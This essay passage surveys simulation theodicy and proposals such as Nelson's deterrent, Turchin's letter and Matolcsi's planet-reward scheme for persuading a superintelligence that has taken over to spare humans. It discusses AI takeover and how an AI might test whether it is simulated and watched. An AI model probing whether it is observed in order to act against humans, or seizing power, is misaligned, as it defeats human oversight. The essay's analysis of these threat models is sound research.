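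Sparing humans would take so few resources that the many-gods objection would cancel the reason for mercy only if the two chances, a and j, matched to within about one part in 740,000. If a were larger than j by even that much, the machine would have a reason to destroy humans, even if destroying them used slightly more resources than leaving them alone. The machine's choice would therefore depend almost entirely on which treatment of humans it thinks the simulators are more likely to favor.

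A superintelligence also has more reason than most people to suspect that it is simulated. Bostrom suggests that simulators might pay special attention to outstanding individuals, so that someone as prominent as Elon Musk has extra reason to suspect this. A machine about to take over the world would be even more prominent. It could also better guess what its simulators want, because people who expect to build a superintelligence have an obvious reason to simulate one first, and they would care a lot about what it does to its makers.

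Some people want to give AI systems this suspicion deliberately. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes a "Simulation Theology", a worldview for AI based on the idea that reality is a simulation. He compares it to religious and other beliefs that restrain psychopaths by convincing them that someone is always watching and that consequences are inevitable. Such a belief might restrain a system that can't examine where its beliefs came from. A superintelligence that traced the belief to its training would know that humans had put it there to protect themselves, and would need other evidence about real simulators.

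The evidence a superintelligence found might not favour mercy after a takeover. Engineers testing whether they can trust an AI would probably fail it as soon as it seized power. They would be unlikely to forgive it because it then left humans a little sunlight, and would have even less reason to reward it. A superintelligence that had already taken over could hope for a reward only from simulators who reward mercy even after a takeover.

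## Simulation theodicy: why a moral examiner would create a world with so much suffering

A simulator that rewards mercy presumably thinks the weak matter, yet it made, or at least allowed, a world in which weak creatures suffer in enormous numbers. Fawns burn in forest fires that nobody lit. A common frog lays a thousand or more eggs at a time, and in a stable population only two of all her young, on average, live to breed. Parasites and starvation were killing animals hundreds of millions of years before humans existed. A simulator that would punish a farmer for keeping hens in cages would need to justify causing or allowing all this suffering.

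Believers in God have long faced the same difficulty, known as the problem of evil. The world's suffering seems to conflict with the existence of a creator who knows about it, could prevent it and is good. A theodicy explains why such a creator would permit suffering, and a simulation theodicy explains why simulators would. Philosophers distinguish moral evil, such as murder, from natural evil, such as disease and earthquakes, which no human chose. *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* (Utopia or Dystopia, 2013) adds a reason to judge simulators harshly. It argues that a civilization able to create conscious people would almost certainly have escaped pain and death itself, so it would be bringing back two horrors.

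### Free will and the forming of character

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga gave the best-known modern version of the free will argument in 1974. He held that, other things being equal, a world whose creatures freely do more good than evil is worth more than a world without free creatures. He also argued that even God can't make creatures free and guarantee that they never choose wrongly. A simulator could make the same argument about animal suffering on farms, since preventing every farmer from building a cage would remove the choice it wanted to examine. But the argument doesn't explain suffering that nobody in the simulation chose to cause, such as that of a fawn burned in a forest fire.

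John Hick argued in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966) that people start out immature and form their characters by facing real hardship. Courage and compassion would have no use in a world where nothing could hurt anyone. Hick thought critics pictured God as someone building a cage for a pet, which a kind owner would make as comfortable as possible. He rejected this picture because humans are unfinished persons who need something else more than comfort. For a hen, though, the pet owner's standard seems right, because confinement doesn't make her braver and she would be better off with a better cage.

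Hick knew that animal suffering was a problem for his theodicy. He suggested that animals exist because humans can come to God freely only if they find themselves part of a natural order in which God is not obvious. It is hard to see why animals would have to feel pain to serve that purpose.

In *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part III*, David Kyle Johnson (2012) attacks Richard Swinburne's similar argument that natural disasters give people opportunities for generosity and courage. No doctor who flies out to a disaster is glad that it happened. Johnson imagines a James Bond villain who causes disasters with a giant laser and thinks he is doing everyone a favour by creating these opportunities. We would lock him in an asylum. Johnson is arguing about God, but the villain looks much more like a simulator, because he is a finite person who uses a powerful machine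 to hurt some people in order to improve other people's characters.

### Blaming the simulators instead of God

Johnson (2011) argues in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* that disasters follow from the laws of nature, and that a perfectly good God would not have designed laws with that result. Believers who claim to know that God exists should therefore conclude that someone else designed this universe, and that it is most likely a computer simulation. Johnson expected them to find this conclusion very unpalatable.

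Johnson imagines the simulators as ordinary people with better computers. In part I of the blog series (2012), he suggests they could be historians who want to see how the Second World War would have gone if Hitler had known about D-Day, politicians trying out laws, or people playing a very good version of *The Sims*. He argues that if programmers chose to include an earthquake, it is a moral evil for which they are to blame, and that this excuses God.

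Barry Dainton's *Natural evil* (2020) defends this solution, which he first proposed in 2002. He compares the amount of disease in our world to the amount of violence in the *Grand Theft Auto* games, since in both cases the designers put it there. Dainton expects the descendants of today's game programmers to be neither all-knowing nor perfectly good. He points out that childhood cancers kill about 80,000 children a year, while elephants, which have twenty copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, rarely get cancer. Humans have only one copy, which is easier to attribute to a careless programmer than to a loving God.

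Dainton answers two objections:

- If the world is a kind of fiction, then its scriptures are fiction too, and believers lose their reasons for believing in God. Dainton replies that a simulation can copy events that really happened in base reality, and that most arguments for God work equally well at any level. He finds a precedent in Basilides, a second-century Gnostic who taught that lesser beings had made our world, the lowest of 365 heavens.
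- A good God would not permit a technology that people could use to build hells, like those in Iain Banks's novel *Surface Detail*. Dainton replies that the laws of nature already let people cause terrible suffering, and that most simulated lives may be well worth living. That is harder to believe of tadpoles.

Dustin Crummett (2021) compares simulators with the demons or first human sinners whom older theodicies blame for suffering. Human sin cannot easily explain why animals suffered long before humans existed, and a war between angels and demons would probably not have produced laws precise enough to support life. Simulators avoid both problems because they could have designed the world that we see. Crummett allows that they may be indifferent to us, or reckless. They might not have realized that their creatures would be conscious, although they must have known there was some chance of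 it. A simulator with this excuse could hardly condemn a cook who boils lobsters without being sure whether they feel it, because the cook is in much the same position.

Johnson, Dainton and Crummett defend God by blaming the world's suffering on simulators. Anyone who hopes that simulators will reward the merciful needs a defence of the simulators themselves.

### Whether caring simulators would have made this world

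David Chalmers's *Reality+* (2022) does not offer much of a theodicy. The simulator he describes created the world and may have great power over it and knowledge of it, but is not necessarily good. He thinks simulators would have the same motives that people have for running simulations today, such as science, engineering and prediction. These motives explain why someone might build a painful world, but they do not excuse it. In the chapter *Do simulated lives matter?*, Chalmers asks when it is permissible to create a simulation. He holds that simulated humans matter as much as other humans if consciousness is what counts. He says it would clearly be wrong to create a million conscious beings who spend their whole existence in agony.

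Our world is not very bad for most people. *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis*, a forum essay, considers the excuse that simulators owe their creatures only a world with more good than evil overall. But a world could meet that standard because its people were happy, even if its hens only suffered.

Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, disagrees with Chalmers's suggestion that living in a simulation wouldn't be too bad. If we were simulated, he argues, everything bad in the world would seem to reflect its makers' cruelty or "callous disregard". He would rather depend on a large, stable rock than on simulators. Schwitzgebel also thinks that if we are simulated, there is a significant chance that the simulation is small or brief. That would slightly weaken the moral case against the simulators, because if the simulation began last week, nearly all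 the animals in the fossil record never lived or suffered.

Christophe Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, thinks that Johnson, Dainton and Crummett explored only one side of the problem. They used simulation to explain suffering, but suffering is far more certain than simulation, so Facal asks what suffering implies about whether we are simulated. He argues as follows:

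1. Simulators would have nearly complete knowledge of their simulation and power over it.
2. Only a highly cooperative civilization could build one on this scale.
3. Cooperative civilizations tend to widen their moral circle, meaning the range of beings whose interests they take into account.
4. They would therefore be unlikely to inflict widespread suffering on conscious beings.
5. There is widespread suffering, so we probably do not live in a simulation.

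Facal supports the third step with human history, citing the abolition of slavery and judicial torture, votes for women, the decline of violence and, since the nineteenth century, the growth of animal welfare movements. But the same period also produced the factory farm. Enslaved people could revolt and women could organize, and both could cooperate with those who had excluded them. Hens can't do any of this, so the need for cooperation gives a civilization no reason to be kind to them.

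Facal considers several excuses for the simulators. One sadist might have acted alone, though Facal doubts that one person would have the resources to simulate a universe. The simulation might have taught its makers how to prevent a pandemic, though they could perhaps have learned this from simulated beings that felt nothing. They might also be running our world at a thousand years a second and not have noticed the suffering yet. At that speed, they could easily miss all of recorded history, which would take about five seconds, but 500 million years of animal life would take almost six days. Facal replies to all of these excuses that every such detail makes the hypothesis less probable.

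### Lincoln Cannon's compassionate creators

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon advocate of using technology to enhance humanity, reaches the opposite conclusion. He and Joseph West first formulated the New God Argument in 2008. The latest version, which Cannon (2026) published in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity probably won't become extinct before it evolves into a superhuman civilization.
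2. That civilization will probably decentralize power, rather than concentrate it in a single dominant authority.
3. Either humanity will probably become extinct first, or it will probably centralize power, or superhuman civilizations are probably more compassionate than we are.
4. So superhuman civilizations are probably more compassionate than we are.
5. A superhuman humanity will probably create many worlds that emulate its own history, in which case a superhuman civilization probably created ours.

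Cannon argues that people who trust in humanity's superhuman future should also trust that compassionate creators made this world. He does not claim to have proved that God exists.

The compassion depends on the third premise. In *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, Cannon (2024) defends this premise by arguing that intelligent beings tend to cooperate with others of similar power, and that cooperation taken to its limit looks just like compassion. This could well be true of how simulators treat each other. But they are far more powerful than humans, and the gap between them and other animals is even wider, so the argument doesn't show that they would be compassionate toward either. In the same way, the people of a farming village can share their tools and look after their widows, and still slaughter their pigs every autumn.

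Marek Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, asks whom the superhumans would have compassion for, and whether animals would be included. He is not convinced by an earlier version of the argument, in which Cannon inferred greater compassion from more widely spread destructive power. Cannon supported this inference by noting that violence fell and civil liberties grew as governments became more powerful, but that is, if anything, evidence for concentrating power.

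Wójtowicz also shows that the deduction is valid only if "probably" means a chance above one half. Even then, two probable premises may not make the conclusion probable. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a superhuman civilization decentralizes power, and a 75 percent chance that a decentralized one is more compassionate than ours. The chance that a civilization is both is then only 45 percent. The overall chance of compassion would exceed one half only if centralized civilizations were sometimes compassionate too.

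In an early version of his argument, Cannon claimed that the makers of our world probably treat us at least as well as they expect their own makers to treat them. This applies the old rule about inferiors and superiors to simulators. It resembles Bostrom's virtuous circle, in which simulators behave well because they may be judged themselves. But simulators who feared judgement would surely hesitate before creating a world full of parasites. So our simulators, if we have any, probably either don't expect to be judged or expect their judges not to mind.

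Cannon's own theodicy, in *Would It Be Moral to Create a World like Ours?* (2012), is that nothing justifies any specific evil, but the risk of evil may be worth taking. He thinks compassionate creators want their creatures to become compassionate creators too, and must gradually let go of them, as parents do. People take a similar risk when they have children. This view is close to Hick's, with world-making as the final stage of a person's development.

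However, suffering cannot prepare a fawn to create a world. Cannon could reply that humans could not have evolved without animal ancestors, but most animals were not our ancestors. The moa, a giant flightless bird, lived in New Zealand for millions of years before humans arrived, and its suffering in that time shaped nobody's character.

### Excuses that apply to animals

A simulator could avoid the problem by making animals that feel nothing, because a test of mercy requires only that the person taking it believes there is a victim. When the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested obedience in the early 1960s, he told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks. The man was an actor, and the shocks were fake. Critics suspected that some of the volunteers had guessed this, so in 1972 Charles Sheridan and Richard King repeated the experiment with real shocks and a real puppy.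 Simulators would not need a real victim to convince their subjects, because they control everything the subjects see.

Whether they could do this depends on how they built the world. Dainton describes three kinds of simulation. In one, a computer produces the minds of the inhabitants, so its programmers could leave hens without minds. In another, machines feed false experiences to living brains, and a hen could be just part of those experiences. In the third, simulators build an artificial world out of ordinary matter, like the enormous film set in *The Truman Show*, and real hens living there would feel what they normally feel.

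If animals felt nothing, the case for treating them mercifully would also be undermined. A person who trusts that good examiners would not let hens suffer can conclude that her hens feel nothing, and go on eating them. The examiners could punish only people who thought they were causing pain, and she would not be one of them. So the better people think their examiners are, the less reason they have to spare hens. The same reasoning cannot explain away human suffering, since people know that their own pain is real. Bostrom once suggested that simulators might have planted false memories of pain, but as Facal notes, this does not help anyone who is in pain now.

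Simulators could instead let animals suffer and compensate them afterwards. In *Why God Allows Undeserved Horrendous Evil*, Scott Hill imagines an animal whose whole life on Earth was bad and ended in a forest fire. He argues that God could permissibly allow this under certain conditions, and defends a version of the "non-identity" theodicy. Such theodicies rely on the fact that a different history would have produced different creatures. The animal could not have lived in a much better world, because other animals would have lived there instead. If a happy afterlife then makes its existence good on the whole, it may have little to complain about.

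Simulators could easily compensate animals for their suffering. Broiler chickens typically live for about six weeks, so one pleasant year afterwards would last more than eight times as long. Simulators could still punish the farmer, just as courts punish burglars whose victims have insurance. But compensation would give him a strange defence, because if every hen goes on to a better life, killing her painlessly benefits her by bringing that life forward, while leaving her alive and free only delays it. The simulators would then have to punish him for his intentions or for the pain he caused, rather than for the killing itself.

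Another excuse is that the simulators are limited. Perhaps they chose the starting conditions and could not interfere afterwards, or did not know which of their creatures were conscious. But these limits would also make them bad judges. Simulators who don't know that hens feel pain can't tell whether a farmer is cruel, and simulators who can copy a merciful person into a better world when she dies could presumably do the same for a fawn. They might be unable to intervene while the simulation runs but able to inspect a recording later. That would explain why they didn't save the fawn, but they would still have chosen to start a world they couldn't stop.

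Indifference explains the suffering most easily. Simulators who care about animals no more than most people do would have no reason to prevent it, and no reason of their own to punish cruelty to animals. They might still study such cruelty to learn about people, as Sheridan and King did when they studied obedience. In that case a person's treatment of hens would matter only as far as it predicted something else, such as how that person would treat the simulators.

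### The examiner as the author of the suffering

A simulator can judge how humans treat animals and also create a world in which animals suffer, without contradicting itself. It may regard animals as test equipment, or it may care about them and think that some great purpose outweighs their suffering. A medical researcher can consistently infect mice to develop a vaccine and condemn a neighbour who kicks his dog out of bad temper, because a vaccine is a better reason to harm an animal. But the purpose has to require the suffering, and testing mercy does not, since hens that feel nothing would test humans just as well. A simulator that cares about hens must therefore have made them suffer for some reason besides the test. It might have needed to rerun evolution accurately, though it is unclear why a caring simulator would want to do so in full detail.

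The amount of suffering is therefore evidence against caring simulators, but much weaker evidence against simulators in general. Suppose that we start with a one in three chance of being simulated, as before, and that half of all simulators care about every creature that can suffer. Suppose also that a world would be a tenth as likely to contain this much suffering if it had a caring simulator as if it had an indifferent one or none.

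| Origin of our world | Chance before considering suffering | Relative likelihood of this much suffering | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 2/3 | 1 | 78% |
| Indifferent simulator | 1/6 | 1 | 20% |
| Caring simulator | 1/6 | 0.1 | 2% |

Facal is right that suffering lowers the chance that we are simulated, here from 33 to 22 percent. The chance that a caring simulator made our world falls much further, from 17 to 2 percent. These figures assume that a world with this much suffering is ten times less likely if a caring simulator made it than otherwise. The factor of ten is a guess, and a good theodicy would make it smaller.

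This strongly affects the many-gods objection. In the earlier illustration, the chance that simulators reward mercy was 1 in 3,000, and the chance that they reward its opposite was 1 in 4,000. If only caring simulators reward mercy and only indifferent ones reward its opposite, the chances become about 1 in 25,500 and 1 in 3,400. Simulators are then more likely to reward the opposite of mercy, so a person who trusted these numbers would have a selfish reason to be merciless.

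A superintelligence deciding whether to spare humans need not reach the same conclusion. Engineers who simulate an AI to test whether it is safe could reward it for sparing humans without caring about animals, so animal suffering is no evidence against the existence of such simulators.

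## The proposal to reward AIs in future simulations for sparing humans

Humans might one day run such tests themselves, and they could announce in advance what they will reward. An AI that read the announcement would no longer have to guess what its simulators want. Several writers have therefore proposed that people commit now to later building simulations that reward AIs for sparing humans, if humanity survives to build them.

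### Nelson's deterrent and the letters that followed

Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who posted it in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI. Nelson asked readers to suppose that in 2040 people will build either a friendly AI or a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out some calculation to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI has absorbed the internet and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone. Nelson asked what anyone could do in 2007 to deter it if nothing could make the friendly AI more likely.

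He answered with a public promise. If the friendly AI arrives, he will ask it in about 2050 to simulate the rogue AI that might have been built instead, with the goals and observations it would have had. The simulation will run until the copy is about to decide whether to destroy mankind. If the copy chooses to do so, he will switch it off before it can finish its calculation. If it makes itself friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate, he will let it finish. A real rogue in 2040 would know about the promise but could not tell whether it was the original or the copy.

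The philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case in 2004, as Nelson noted in the blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). Dr. Evil, safe in his base on the moon, learns that philosophers on Earth have made an exact duplicate of him in an exact duplicate of the base, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should surrender because he may be the duplicate. Nelson admitted that no human would change course because of such an argument, but he thought an AI might.

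Elsewhere on the blog, Nelson valued the outcome for the AI at 1 if it takes over with no regard for people, 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them a reasonable amount of freedom, and 0 if a simulator switches it off. If the chance that it is in a simulation is p, ruthlessness is worth 1 − p on average and restraint is worth 0.999, so restraint is better when p exceeds one in a thousand.

Nelson also limited what people would have to do to keep his promise. They would have to spend at most about a hundred-thousandth of their future resources, and nobody would have to do anything they found blatantly unethical. In return, the promise had to improve humanity's prospects by at least the same proportion, for example by lowering the chance of humanity's destruction from 50 percent to 49.9995 percent.

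In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" for a related way to control an AI. The AI thinks it may be in a simulation, so it tries to behave as its simulators would wish. This method requires no promises and no actual simulators, because the AI's suspicion is enough to restrain it.

Alexey Turchin, who wrote *Message to Any Future AI*, thought a rogue AI might not believe Nelson's promise. It might doubt that people would ever build a friendly AI, that Nelson would have any say over it, or that the friendly AI could model the rogue accurately. Turchin therefore appealed to anyone who might be testing the AI, including aliens and the AI's own later versions. He also asked the AI to do more than let humans survive. If an AI that ruled a galaxy devoted a millionth of its resources to acting benevolently, humans would have the energy of 100,000 stars. One of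 his text's roughly forty arguments is that an AI can reverse a decision to spare humans but not a decision to kill them. He estimated that publishing the text raised humanity's chances of survival by about 1 percent.

Others have also addressed future machines. Turchin mentions the artist George Widener, who makes intricate pictures out of numbers, hoping that an AI will enjoy solving them and want to keep people around. Miller and three co-authors wrote the letter *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023), which Chakrabarti (2025) revised. The revised letter suggests that the AI's designers may have run a massive number of simulations before creating it, and that if it is in a simulation, it will probably fare better by treating humans well. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation* addresses a simulator that values only paperclips, and appeals to the usefulness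 of humans rather than to morality.

Chakrabarti and the letter's earlier authors personally commit to treating kindly any AI they ever have power over and believe deserves moral concern. The commitment is generous, but it fails the dependence condition, because it would give no reason to spare anyone to an AI that expected kindness whatever it did.

### Matolcsi's scheme

Matolcsi's post of September 2024 is the fullest statement of the idea, and it relies on a reward instead of Nelson's punishment. His scheme has five steps:

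1. Humans build a superintelligence that shares their goals, and they settle a large part of the universe.
2. They spend a small fraction of their resources on simulating societies that are about to build a superintelligence. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over its world. If computers can't manage this, humans could let life evolve on real planets under a sky of fake stars.
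3. When an AI with goals of its own takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch it. It may stop people from building other dangerous AIs, but otherwise it must not harm them. It must then rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm humans, and so that people can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. It must bind itself in this way before it becomes much cleverer or better informed, and before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation. Building far more intelligent successors would break this rule, and so would colonizing space on a large scale, since the simulators would then have to simulate a much bigger world.
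5. If the AI complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own universe, to use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it does not comply, they stop it, and the best it can expect is a computer to run on.

The timing in step 4 addresses a problem with several of the earlier arguments, that a superintelligence may discover that nobody is above it. An AI in base reality that spread across the galaxy would become steadily surer that it was not in a simulation, because few simulators would create so much, but by then it would already have made itself unable to harm humans. Even an AI that follows causal decision theory could accept these terms while it was still uncertain, because inside a simulation its commitment would cause the reward.

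Ten planets is only an illustrative figure, but Matolcsi gives enough detail for a price list.

| What the AI does | What Matolcsi would pay |
|---|---|
| Leaves humans alive and free on Earth | 10 planets, minus a share for those it killed while taking over |
| Also improves the Earth in ways people approve of | 10 more planets |
| Leaves only part of humanity alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills people's bodies but runs their scanned minds in a virtual world | 2 planets, if the copies are conscious |
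| Harms humans, or investigates first | No planets, but probably a computer to run on |

He would offer different terms to an AI that wanted only to survive or to complete some limited task. The AI would be certain to get what it wanted if it built a successor that shared human goals and handed over power to that successor, which could be under orders to protect the original AI. If the AI merely spared humans, it would have a 50 percent chance of getting what it wanted, and if it harmed them without need, at most 25 percent.

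Suppose that in base reality such an AI would be certain to survive if it kept power but only 90 percent likely to survive if it handed power over. If q is its credence that it is in a rewarding simulation, it does better by handing over power when 0.5q is greater than 0.1(1 − q), or when q is greater than one in six. Matolcsi would also give at least as large a reward to an AI that chose not to scheme and let its training align it with human goals. Otherwise AIs would have a reason to seize power just to be rewarded for giving it back.

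### A trade between worlds that succeed and worlds that fail

Matolcsi regards the proposal as acausal trade, much like the exchange between branches that one of Soares's readers suggested. Humans in worlds where they kept control of AI give planets to AIs that would have been merciful, and AIs in worlds where humans lost control leave humans the Earth because they predict this reward.

Both sides can gain because they value resources differently. A paperclip maker with linear goals gives up one planet and gets ten. Most humans' goals have diminishing returns, so people who owned billions of galaxies would hardly miss ten planets, but they care a lot about whether their friends and their friends' children live. Matolcsi compares the arrangement to insurance, which people buy before they know whether they will be among the lucky. The trade would be bad for someone who wanted as many happy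 lives as possible, since saving one planet means giving up ten that could have been full of life.

Running the simulations makes the trade easier for an AI to accept. An AI committed to acausal trade might need only a prediction of what the humans would do, but Matolcsi expects that the first AI to take over may not reason this way. It might still recognize that it could be in a simulation and that its simulators could reward it.

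Matolcsi published the post mainly so that an AI would read it and learn that at least one person wants to run such simulations. Without the post, the AI could only guess whether people would want to. One person's wish to run them is evidence that people in more successful worlds would want to as well. He has said he will put many of his own resources into the scheme if he lives to see that future, and he thinks a small number of people could supply all the resources it needs.

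### The break-even credence

An AI with linear goals can work out whether to accept. Suppose that sparing humans costs it one planet in base reality and earns it R planets in a rewarding simulation. With q as its credence that it is in such a simulation, it gains R with probability q and loses one planet with probability 1 − q. Sparing therefore pays when

qR > 1 − q, or q > 1/(1 + R)

If an AI is offered ten planets, the confidence threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If it is offered only two, the threshold rises to about 33 percent.

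The simulators can raise q by running more simulations. Suppose that humans keep control of AI in one civilization in a hundred, and that an AI considers itself equally likely to be any of the AIs, simulated or not, in its position. For every civilization that succeeds, 99 fail, each with one AI in base reality. If each successful civilization runs ten rewarding simulations, then 10 of every 109 such AIs, or 9.2 percent, are in one, which is just enough.

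The successful civilization pays a hundred planets in all. It could instead run a single simulation and pay a hundred planets there, and an AI with linear goals would find the offer equally good. What matters to such an AI is the total payment. If w is the share of civilizations that succeed, B is what each of them spends on rewards, and c is what an AI gives up by sparing humans, the offer is good enough when

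wB > (1 − w)c

Matolcsi would still rather give a million AIs ten planets each than give one AI ten million planets. The total is the same, but running many simulations makes it likely that an AI is in one, which may persuade an AI that does not calculate in this way.

### The cost of delay

A planet may be only a small part of what the AI gives up, since sparing humans may also delay its spread into space. The universe is expanding, so some distant galaxies move permanently out of reach during any delay. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the region humans could ever affect holds about 20 billion galaxies and shrinks by one part in 5 billion each year. A year's delay loses about three galaxies, and ten planets would not come close to making up for that loss.

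Matolcsi also considers what the AI would lose if alien civilizations were expanding toward Earth and took some of the space it was slow to claim. He reasons that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would probably have reached Earth already. He concludes that the AI loses at most one part in a hundred million of what it could reach for each year it delays.

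That bound is slightly too low. If aliens 100 million light years away in every direction were expanding at nearly the speed of light, the AI would meet them halfway. A year's delay would then shrink the radius of its territory by one part in a hundred million and the volume by about three parts in a hundred million.

Matolcsi's solution is for the simulators to find out how much a delayed AI expects to lose and promise it significantly more than that. He thinks people would readily set aside one part in ten million of their resources for this. The table uses the last inequality to show how often civilizations would have to succeed for that budget to be enough, assuming a hundred billion planets per galaxy.

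| What the AI gives up by sparing humans | Share of the reachable universe | Civilizations that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 5 × 10⁻²² | 5 in a thousand trillion |
| One year, by Ord's figure | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 500 |
| One year, by Matolcsi's bound | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 11 |
| One year, with the bound corrected | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 in 13 |

The scheme therefore requires very few resources if the AI gives up only a planet, but delay can make it require many. A bigger budget or a shorter delay would help. Greenblatt's estimate of a delay of less than a month would reduce the last three shares by a factor of at least twelve.

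The AI might also have its own reasons to wait. Ord sees little reason for humans to rush into space, because a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. Matolcsi expects a sensible AI would take time to ensure its successors had the right goals before it launched probes it might lose control of. If it planned to wait a year anyway, it could build its factories on Mars and lose little by sparing the Earth.

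Delay also affects which kind of mercy the AI chooses because, by Greenblatt's estimate, it would probably give up far more by preserving the Earth than by keeping humans as digital minds. If the simulators gave the AI ten planets for sparing living humans and two for keeping scanned ones, the eight extra planets would be far too few to make it choose living humans. The difference between the two rewards would have to grow with what the AI loses by delaying.

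### Offers and threats

An offer leaves the other party better off than if nobody had made it, while a threat leaves it worse off. In Nelson's example, the AI would expect a payoff of 1 if he had never made his promise, but at most 0.999 once the promise is credible, so the promise is a mild threat. Matolcsi's scheme is an offer, because his paperclip maker loses one planet's worth of paperclips in the worlds where it wins but gains more than that elsewhere.

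Soares had argued against threatening simulated AIs with eternal torture unless they hand over half the universe. Part of the case against such threats is that a smart AI would refuse to give in. Carrying out a threat uses resources, and the threatener benefits only if the victim gives in beforehand. If people can predict that an AI will never give in, they have no reason to threaten it. An AI that also refused every offer would only miss out on the planets it was offered.

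Matolcsi objects to threats mainly on moral grounds, though he thinks Soares may be right that they would fail. He thinks it is wrong to set out to make things as bad as possible by another agent's standards, and worse if that agent can suffer. Nelson didn't propose torture either, and he exempted people from inflicting pain on simulated beings if their society forbade it. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), he acknowledged that an AI might classify even his kind of deterrence as coercion, and then ignore it or retaliate.

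An offer is harder to tell from a threat when the AI wants only to survive. The simulators create the AI and may then switch it off, which sounds like a threat. But without the scheme this particular AI would never have existed, so any chance of a long life may be a gain. Matolcsi leaves even uncooperative AIs some chance of survival, partly because he wants every AI to benefit from being created.

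### The simulators' duties to the beings they create

The scheme would put humans at the top of a small hierarchy of minds. They would create AIs and whole populations of simulated people to influence what happens in other worlds, and could delete any of them at will. Some of these people might die in takeovers that the humans had arranged to watch.

Matolcsi proposes a strict rule that everyone the simulators create must eventually be happy to have been created. Ideally, the people and animals in a simulation would feel nothing, or consenting actors from outside would play them. If an AI could detect these substitutes, the simulators would have to use conscious beings and give them an afterlife good enough that even those who had suffered badly ended up grateful. He concedes that some people think nothing can make up for certain harms.

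Animals would be difficult to include. A realistic simulation of even the last year before a takeover would contain tens of billions of farm animals that would need to be compensated. A hen also can't look back on her life and be grateful for it, so for her the rule could only mean that her life, including whatever came afterwards, was good overall. Simulators could avoid the problem by simulating the animals without feelings, since they would be rewarding the AI for how it treated humans.

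They couldn't do the same with the AI. If they made sure that no AI in their simulations was conscious, then an AI that knew it was conscious would also know that it was in base reality, and could kill everyone safely. The simulators must therefore be willing to create AIs that can suffer. Matolcsi is unsure whether they may also tamper with an AI's thoughts, for example to make it underestimate how often humans succeed.

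Under Matolcsi's rule against creating miserable beings, an AI that was constantly unhappy, and could never come to be glad that it existed, could infer that simulators who followed the rule had not made it. Matolcsi accepts that his proposal might not deter such an AI, because he thinks keeping the rule matters more. Nelson had also noted that his own plan might fail if a future society's ethics forbade creating the minds the plan needed.

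### Payment without desert

The scheme does not depend on whether humans deserve mercy. An AI that left humanity alone would earn its ten planets even if every human had kept hens in cages. It would need to estimate how likely someone was to provide the reward, but would have no reason to look into humans' past. This is reciprocity by contract, in which the AI spares humans in exchange for an offered reward.

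The letters to future AIs are in a weaker position than Matolcsi's proposal because they also appeal to the AI's judgement of humanity. Chakrabarti anticipates that an AI will point to how people have treated weaker creatures, an objection Matolcsi doesn't need to answer. Chakrabarti replies that humanity is still a work in progress and that many people have opposed factory farming, but admits that this answer is inadequate.

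Human attitudes to animals could still matter indirectly, if people who are kind to animals are also more willing to give up planets for strangers in other worlds. The link is probably weak. Matolcsi says he would give up planets because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and people who eat meat feel the same about their own friends and families.

Animals can't promise anything, so they would benefit only if the people offering the reward decide to include them. In Matolcsi's proposal, one of the improvements that could earn an AI ten extra planets is ending animal suffering in a way that doesn't bother humans too much. And if an AI turned out to love hunting foxes, he would offer it thirty planets instead of ten, on condition that the foxes were robots that felt nothing.

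## Whether promised simulations would move a superintelligence

An AI that knew it was in base reality could ignore any promise of planets in another universe. It could also ignore the promise if nobody had the resources to keep it, or if other simulators offered more for different behaviour. Soares raised several of these difficulties in 2022 against earlier versions of the idea. Matolcsi replied in 2024, and the two debated at length in the comments, joined by Greenblatt and others.

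### Whether the AI could tell

Soares doubted that humans could keep a superintelligence unsure whether it had left their simulations. Base reality contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could build, and an AI can check for this. It could pick a very large number, use the computers around it to find the prime factors, and multiply them to confirm the answer. It could also make clever trades on the stock market and study how everyone else responded, which would be hard to fake without simulating many human brains. Base reality would also be the first world it had seen that was large enough to explain where it and its makers came from.

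Tests like these would probably expose a simulation run by a present-day AI company. But Matolcsi's simulators would own a large part of a universe and have a superintelligence to help them, so they could supply the factors and simulate the traders. They could also alter what the AI sees, or even how it thinks. If they put the AI on a real planet under fake stars, there would be no simulated physics to detect. The AI also couldn't work out what its simulators could do, since the physics of their world might differ from the physics it knew. And under the scheme, the AI has to bind itself before it runs any such tests.

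Soares also denied that the number of simulations matters. If humans survived in one branch of history in a billion and simulated the AI a trillion times in each, the copies would outnumber the originals by a thousand to one. An AI that counted copies would conclude that it was almost certainly simulated. But a paperclip maker cares how many paperclips exist across all the branches, and the humans would control only a billionth of those branches. Even if they gave the AI everything they had, it would get more paperclips by taking the universe for itself.

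Greenblatt pointed out that the AI may take nearly all of that universe as long as it leaves humans alone. If it gives up a hundred-millionth of its own universe and receives a millionth of another one with equal weight, it has more than if it had refused. Soares agreed that he had misread the terms and withdrew the objection. He still held that the simulations add nothing, because the trade depends on what each side predicts and gives up. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed, and so did Greenblatt for AIs with sensible decision theories. Matolcsi kept the simulations in the proposal for the sake of AIs that reason less well.

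### Where the payment comes from

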